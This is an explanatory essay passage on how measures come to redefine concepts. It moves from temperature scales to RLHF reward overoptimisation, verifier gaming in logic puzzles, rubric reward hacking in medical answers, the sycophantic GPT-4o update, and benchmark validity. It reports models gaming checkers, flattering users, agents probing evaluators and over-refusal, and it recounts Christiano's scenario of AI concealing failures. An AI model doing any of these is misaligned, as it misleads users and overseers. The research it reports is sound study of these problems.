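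Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine without being used up. James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that some of it turns into work, and in 1854 he adopted a new definition. If an ideal engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂, then

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

For example, an engine running between boiling and freezing water would give out about 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in, and turn the other 100 into work. The two temperatures are therefore in the ratio 373 to 273.

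Nobody can build an ideal engine, since it would have no friction and lose no heat. But an ideal gas would expand in proportion to Thomson's new temperature, so a real gas thermometer needed only a correction for how its gas differed from an ideal one. Joule and Thomson estimated that difference by forcing gases through a narrow opening and measuring how much they cooled, since an ideal gas would not cool. The correction to the air thermometer was 0.04 degrees at 40°C and about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

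They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the circularity returned. The physicist Hugh Callendar and the chemist Henri Louis Le Chatelier showed how to deal with it. They assumed that the air thermometer was nearly right, used it to estimate the correction, recalibrated it and repeated the calculation. The NYU notes give their equation for air as

*pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*, with *φ* = 0.001173 (*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³.

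Here *p* is the pressure, *v* the volume, *R* a constant, *p*₀ standard pressure and *T*₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The small quantity *φ* measures how far air departs from an ideal gas. Suppose *R* is known and an uncorrected thermometer at standard pressure reads 300 on the absolute scale. Putting 300 into the formula for *φ* raises the reading to about 300.27. Putting 300.27 back in changes the answer by less than a thousandth of a degree. The correction depends so weakly on the temperature used to calculate it that the error in the first reading barely affects the result.

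Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, then use what they learn with it to improve the standard. This works only if the corrections keep shrinking and lead to the same scale for different gases. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction, without showing that this would happen.

Since 2019 the kelvin, the scientific unit of temperature, has been defined by a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K* (Gavioso, Steur and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to measure temperature in this sense, known as thermodynamic temperature, including the speed of sound in a gas, a gas's response to an electric field and the electrical noise in a resistor. Most calibration still uses a practical scale, the International Temperature Scale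 of 1990. The scientists who maintain that scale publish estimates of how far it departs from thermodynamic temperature, most recently in *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90* (2022). If they had redefined temperature as whatever the 1990 scale gives, all of these differences would be zero by definition.

### Bridgman's operationalism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman would at first have objected to saying that all these methods measure the same thing. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant there. He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that physicists had talked about distant events happening "at the same time" without specifying how to tell. In 1927 Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a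 set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are two concepts. Scientists may use one name for both if the results agree wherever both methods work.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Chang sets out the main objections. If a method of measurement completely defines its concept, the method is automatically valid and nobody can ask whether it measures the right thing. This is the difficulty with defining hunger as hours since the last meal. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel complained that physics would also break up into endless separate concepts of length and temperature, though it aims for a simple and unified account. Einstein defended theoretical concepts that no direct operation measures, as long as the theory as a whole could be tested. It was also unclear what counts as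 an operation. The doctrine excludes very little if calculations on paper count, but it excludes much of physics if only laboratory procedures do.

Bridgman later admitted that his 1927 statement went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he said he had "created a Frankenstein". Chang thinks the doctrine is still useful as a warning about extending a concept beyond the range of its instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood extended temperature in this way in the eighteenth century, when he needed to measure kilns hot enough to melt glass and boil mercury. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and used the shrinkage as his scale. When he converted it to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for his air furnace.

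The chemist John Frederic Daniell had no trusted thermometer for that range either, but he could tell that Wedgwood's figures were wrong. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of a red heat visible in daylight. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and that the little extra fuel or draught needed could not account for such a rise. Daniell could criticise the scale because "temperature" already meant more than the shrinkage of clay. It was also connected with fuel, melting and cooling, and those connections still held at heats the old thermometers could not measure.

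### Could the same thing work for people?

The redefinition of temperature was an improvement partly because instruments with different weaknesses agreed. The physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage when heated, and got about −40°C with all of them. Social measures can sometimes meet this condition. In the hospital study, blood tests and diagnoses both showed illness that the cost figures had missed. But institutions often draw several measures from the same records, so an error in those records affects all of them.

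Thermometry also acquired a theory that specified how far each instrument should depart from the ideal. Few social categories have such a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty, race and the quality of PhD programmes are too varied for a single scale. One household may have a low income and good health, and another a higher income and a disabled child. No law like Thomson's determines which is poorer. Cartwright and Runhardt recommend separate measures, or a table of indicators, chosen to suit the purpose. Medicine is better placed, because physiology explains why a test of kidney function should predict certain illnesses.

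Instruments changed what people meant by temperature, and people used what they already knew about heat to identify bad instruments. The same two-way correction is possible in principle for social categories, and the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm did test a better label. It depends on whether anyone collects evidence against the measure and has the authority to change it. Wedgwood's critics could test his measurements with a crucible and a fire, but a man wrongly recorded as a fighter may be dead and unable to dispute the record.

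The largest difference is that a kettle, unlike a person, can't change its behavior to get a better reading. Measuring can still disturb its temperature, just as a cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea. When Fahrenheit mixed liquids, the vessel's own temperature altered the result. The NYU notes describe a correction Chang suggests, which is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat. Each round reduces the error because the vessel always responds in the same way. An applicant who learns how a school is measured may respond in a new way each year. Some measurements of people have errors more like the vessel's. A patient's blood pressure often rises in a clinic, but doctors can check it against readings taken at home. An institution can also keep its measure secret to prevent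 gaming, although this makes it harder for people to challenge mistakes.

Social categories can therefore meet parts of the standard, and they do so best when what they measure is partly physical. An institution that wants to replace an old judgment with a measure of "need" or "quality" needs evidence that these conditions hold for its own measure, because the thermometer's success is not enough to justify the change.

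### Statistical and clinical prediction

People may still do better with an imperfect measure than with expert judgment. Paul Meehl, who helped introduce construct validity, made the best-known case for statistical rules in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of a statistical rule, such as forecasts of which prisoners would break parole or which students would succeed. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

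Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did so in only 6% to 16%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an average advantage of 13% for rules. In hiring, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that experts' overall assessments of candidates correlated at 0.28 with later job performance, and that combining the information by formula raised the correlation to 0.44.

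Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. It gives a previous conviction the same weight on Monday morning as on Friday afternoon, while a person may not. Meehl recognised that experts sometimes know something the formula omits. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But experts tend to make such exceptions too often, and many turn out to be mistakes.

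This evidence supports rules as predictors of recorded outcomes, but it does not show that those outcomes were the right ones to predict. A formula may predict arrests or medical costs better than any expert even when those are the wrong outcomes to predict. Average accuracy also does not distinguish between kinds of mistake, such as missing a dangerous illness and treating a healthy person.

### Discretion drifts too

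A concept can drift even when human discretion replaces a rule. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people hundreds of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to identify the blue ones. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them and paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

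If parole officers behave similarly, an officer whose caseload becomes safer may start to see danger in people who would once have seemed harmless. The officer could do this without noticing, and there would be no written rule to compare with last year's. The drone crew's descriptions in Uruzgan also drifted without any formula. Critics can at least test an explicit rule, and strangers can check it without having to trust the official who applies it.

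That advantage disappears if the rule is secret or if officials can change its settings without keeping a record. An agency that has kept an old formula can run it on this year's cases and count how many decisions would differ. It cannot do this with its staff's judgment from five years ago, although it can ask its present staff to judge some old files again without seeing the original decisions.

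## Training AI on approval and on what can be checked

Developers who train AI models also have to choose between human judgment and a fixed rule. Nobody can write a rule for identifying good answers to most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers train the model on what people approve of. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and much of the recent progress there has come from training models on the results of these checks. Both methods replace the target concept, a helpful or correct answer, with a proxy that a computer can score millions of times.

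### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers that people have written. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. People are too slow to judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers collect a limited number of these comparisons and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them.

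The reward model gives each answer a number *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 73%. If A scores two points more, it is 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

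They then optimise the language model against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates *n* answers, and the method keeps the highest-scoring one.

This process can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict what people would choose, and people may choose an answer that only looks better. In one early experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that perfectly predicted the viewers' choices would still have rewarded this behavior.

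### How quality rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of the reward model's own errors come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and defined its score as true quality. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these judgments, optimised language models against those smaller models, and measured how the gold score changed.

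They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model's output had moved from where it started. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and *d* is its square root. True quality *R*, set to zero at the start, followed two formulas:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling,

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. In both formulas, *α* describes the early gains and *β* describes how quickly further optimisation reduces them.

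Suppose that *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 (invented values) and that a developer uses best-of-*n* sampling. The KL divergence is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each row of the table can be calculated from *n*, the number of answers generated.

| Answers generated (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
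| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The answer that the reward model scores highest out of 22,000 is no better than the one it scores highest out of six, although its score is much higher. The highest-scoring answer out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random. A developer who saw only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement throughout the table.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so developers could optimise against them for longer before quality fell.

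Gao and colleagues blame the fall in true quality mainly on the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the regressional form, with normally distributed noise in the reward model, would only slow the rise in quality. In the extremal form, a pattern that held among the training examples fails outside their range. For example, if longer answers were usually better among the examples, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

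The gold model was trained on human choices, so the experiment could not measure how often people choose the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues called this its main limitation. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

Some methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods accurately, which suggests that the problem comes from optimising hard on limited evidence about what people want.

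How much evidence a developer needs is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. When comparisons are the limit, going from a thousand of them to a million doubles log *M* and so raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. More feedback does allow safer optimisation, but a developer needs a great deal more of it for each further gain.

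### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making people feel certain and increasing their knowledge.

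Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. At first, he argues, people will notice when a proxy fails and replace it with a better one. As the systems grow more complex, this will become too difficult for unaided human reasoning, and people will hand the work to other systems that also pursue measurable goals. An automated police force might then keep complaints low by hiding its failures and pressuring people not to complain. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because such systems would be good at making things look prosperous.

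This could happen even if the word "safety" keeps its current meaning, because people might lose the ability to find out whether they have achieved safety.

The argument depends heavily on people falling behind in improving their proxies. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage from things like click-maximising software. Christiano thought people would most likely avoid a catastrophe, and offered his account as a description of how they might fail. He supported it with plausible examples rather than measurements. AI might also make some goals easier to measure. Reward models are a modest example, since they let developers train for good conversation, which no earlier program could score well.

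### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's widely used chatbot, is a small example of how a system can get better at pleasing people than at helping them. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

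OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding flattery in check.

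Adding a new signal can change which answer training favours, even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank answer. If the developer adds the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment and gives no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the buttons. The company also mentioned changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may press thumbs-up when the model praises a business plan, and learn only weeks later that the plan was bad.

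The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. None of the tests that OpenAI required a model to pass before launch measured flattery. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

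### Rewards from an automatic check

Developers can avoid much of this trouble when a program can check the answer. A verifiable reward is a training signal computed by an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution, a set of software tests or a proof checker. The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to reason. DeepSeek gave the first version of the model, R1-Zero, one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not judge the reasoning itself.

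For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training procedure subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and made the answers with positive results more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only sometimes. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

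DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. It instead trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps using automatic checks. The later R1 model also had to chat and write well, so DeepSeek added preference-based rewards, but only for the last 400 steps of the final training stage, because more steps seemed to lead to reward hacking.

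This explains much of the move toward mathematics and code. A developer with a reliable checker can keep improving a model by adding computing power, whereas a developer with a reward model has to stop before quality falls. DeepSeek expected machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate, but said that tasks such as writing remained an open challenge. Developers can reasonably focus on the tasks where training works best, even if they value other skills too. But their models will then improve fastest at whatever a program can check, unless the improvement carries over to other tasks.

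### Whether the improvement carries over

Gains from training on mathematics sometimes carry over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning with checked answers raised its average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, from 45.7 to 53.2. Training it to imitate another model's solutions lowered the score to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the kind of solution. The drop seems to have come from the training method rather than the subject.

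Those tests still had answers that a program could mark. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended conversation, which has no correct answer. They gave copies of a small model the same amount of training but varied the questions and the source of the reward. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
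|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training on checked mathematics more than doubled both conversation scores, but they levelled off far below those from training on conversation. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, did little better at conversation. More surprisingly, the model trained on conversation nearly matched the others at mathematics without ever being given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise some correct reasoning.

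Another AI model judged the conversations, so the last row shows that training on one model of human preferences raises scores from another. The advantage remained after a correction for length and formatting, which tend to raise scores from such judges. DeepSeek's results show a similar pattern. R1-Zero scored 53.6% on a version of the same conversation test. The final R1 scored 92.3% after training on broader data and preferences, while its score in the mathematics competition was only two points higher than R1-Zero's.

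### Passing the check without doing the task

An automatic check can be a poor proxy. A program that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models doing something similar in logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model gets descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and has to find a general rule that separates them, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west and so on). The checker accepted these lists because it only tested whether an answer gave the right direction for the given trains.

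Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by renaming the trains, which breaks an answer that lists trains by name but not one that gives a rule, such as a rule about red cars. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, sometimes gave such lists, and older models without that training never did. One small GPT-5 model produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Some of the lists were worded to look like rules.

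These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. A training experiment with two identical models provides better evidence. The model trained with the original checker learned to exploit it, while the one whose checker also renamed the trains did not. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and most real tasks have no equally neat way to test for a shortcut.

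*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting answers that the checker wrongly accepted. To detect them, someone has to judge a sample of the answers independently.

### Checklists for answers that no program can check

Developers have tried to bring some of the precision of automatic checks to fields such as medicine by using rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of those judgments. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single number because anyone can read which criteria earned points.

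Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways this fails. One is that the judge may credit something the answer does not contain. When they trained a medical model with a weak judge, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

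The rubric may also leave out something important. In the medical run with the better judge, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same kinds of judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

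*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes the problem to adding up points. Training raised a small medical model's score on the kind of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote to check whether an answer gets the important decision right. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

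The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting a whole group, the doctors' score recovered about a third of what it had lost. This is good evidence that adding up points for separate criteria caused some of the loss.

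The problem is worse in some areas than in others. In the same study, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained models in creative writing and general dialogue, and disagreed with one another about science. All of these judges were AI models, so no doctor has confirmed how much worse the medical answers were. Researchers are testing partial fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training so that a model cannot rely on a fixed template.

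### A proof that a computer checked

In mathematics, passing the check can be nearly the same as reaching the goal. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from what came before, so it rejects arguments that are persuasive but mistaken and arguments that work only for a few examples.

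The checker still tests only the statement someone gives it. People have to read the formal version and decide whether it means what mathematicians intended. The Yang–Mills result is half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A checker also has no information about where the ideas came from. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), the committee said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

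A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a correct proof about the sum of two arbitrary 50-digit numbers too. In this case, physicists and mathematicians had decided long before that the question was important. If developers instead rewarded a model for the number of new theorems it proved, it could earn unlimited reward from valid proofs of trivial ones.

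### Whether the model drifts or its developers do

Either the model or its developers can drift in these cases. In model drift, a model learns to produce whatever scores well, while its developers still want something else and can recognise the difference if they look. In developer drift, the developers come to use "helpful" or "capable" to mean that a model scores well. Only developer drift is redefinition, because it makes a high-scoring model helpful by definition.

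The evidence for model drift is strong. Gao and colleagues, Helff and colleagues and both medical studies compared the training score with a separate measure and found that the two diverged. Helff's experiment also shows that the choice of checker caused the divergence. Most of these experiments used small models, and most used another AI model in place of human judgment, so they are better evidence that drift happens than of how large it is in the products people use. For more advanced systems, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that had misbehaved during a security test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them.

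The evidence for developer drift is much thinner. OpenAI overruled its expert testers because the measurements were favourable, which is how such a drift might begin. But the company deferred to a proxy for one decision and still knew what it had meant by "helpful". Its written guidelines for model behaviour had discouraged flattery all along, and within days it called the flattering model a mistake. It also promised to let testers' judgments block future releases even when the measurements look good.

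Research papers provide a weaker sign. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published work on rubric training reports the rubric score, so a reader would have seen the medical model's gain of more than five points but not its much larger loss. Huan and colleagues observe that mathematics became a popular "proxy task" for reasoning because its answers are easy to check. Researchers who call mathematics a proxy have not yet confused it with reasoning, but people who see only the scores might.

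No study like Passi and Barocas's account of CarCorp has followed how a leading AI company decides what its models should be good at. The surrogation experiments make it plausible that AI developers drift toward what they can measure, but the participants were not AI developers. Past release decisions would provide better evidence, especially how often a company held back a model because the people who used it thought it was worse, even though it had passed every test.

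## AI benchmarks and the meaning of intelligence and safety

AI companies judge progress towards their largest goals, general intelligence and safety, largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks also "help determine what these systems are taken to be". One of their examples is toxic language, which many developers measure with Perspective API, an automated rating service. Its ratings became an accepted standard despite known biases. A team that defines "toxic" by these ratings cannot count a cruel sentence as toxic if the service rates it as harmless.

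### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, adapt a scheme from political science that separates four levels.

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which specifies what observable things count.
- The measurement instrument is the set of tasks, instructions and scoring rules that puts the definition into practice.
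- The measurements are the resulting scores.

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups. It defines demeaning language by choosing certain groups and patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals, then writes instructions for annotators and counts the patterns they find. If the list of patterns leaves out slurs, the problem is in the definition, and better annotators won't fix it. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a problem with the instrument instead. People who know nothing about programming can debate whether the definition should include slurs, as long as the team has written it down.

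Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without writing a definition in between. The well-known mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath, for instance, start from different ideas of mathematical reasoning. MATH is based on "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath on AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Without a written definition, people can easily treat the score as the definition, because it is the only precise thing they can point to.

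### ARC-AGI-3 at each level

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, publishes a definition of it. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, according to R&D World. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports how a much newer model did.

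| Level | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Background concept | General intelligence, in all the senses people give it |
| Systematised concept | The ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can |
| Instrument | The games, a count of the actions a player uses, and the software that connects a model to a game |
| Measurement | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize connected it to the games in two ways. With the standard software, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With software that used OpenAI's own features, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard software, but a paying customer would presumably use OpenAI's features. The definition does not mention memory, so it does not determine which score is right, and ARC Prize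 publishes both.

Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" also depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. But its best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand attempts at a game, including bonuses.

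ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It now writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. Its staff can therefore describe a case in which the benchmark would be wrong, where a system wins every game but fails at open-ended work. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and says it reached the benchmark's ceiling at 99.9%, a score it achieved in only one of the two set-ups.

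The case for Astra's intelligence includes evidence beyond benchmarks. OpenAI also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which mathematicians had posed for their own reasons long before anyone wanted to test an AI system. Branford and Kraft are sceptical of claims that AI approaches human reasoning, arguing that the benchmarks behind those claims are weak and that the companies making the claims profit from them. Both are fair criticisms of a benchmark score, but neither applies to a correct proof of a previously unproved result.

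### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how carefully researchers design language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what was being measured, but judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Roughly six in ten benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. A contested definition is much better than none, since a reader who disagrees with it knows what the score leaves out. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.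 Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Many designers also used whatever questions were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test models. Contestants may not use calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do harder arithmetic.

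These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample ends in 2024, so later designers may have done better.

### Tests with different names and similar results

A review of articles can show that designers gave no evidence of validity, but it can't show whether their benchmarks work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead examined the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, after which they dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from a benchmark of something else.

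The capability benchmarks passed only the first half of this test. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks of knowledge. By contrast, safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two were more likely to agree if an AI judge had marked the answers in both than if both were supposed to measure the same thing.

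The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise this score by improving a model's reasoning, without changing its assumptions about men and women. Recent commercial releases often report this score as their only measure of bias, so the reductions in bias they report may partly reflect better reading comprehension.

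Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. A generally strong model will do well on tests of both knowledge and reasoning, and the analysis did not control for general ability. Safety may also be several different things, in which case two sound benchmarks can disagree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and present weak agreement as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely rather than as proof that it is bad.

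Researchers have already repaired at least one safety measure. Early benchmarks rewarded a model for refusing harmful requests, so a model could score well by refusing nearly everything. Researchers then built tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Models that score higher on refusing harmful requests tend to score lower on these tests. The repair was possible because people could still recognise that a model with an excellent safety score was too cautious to be useful.

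### Definitions of general intelligence

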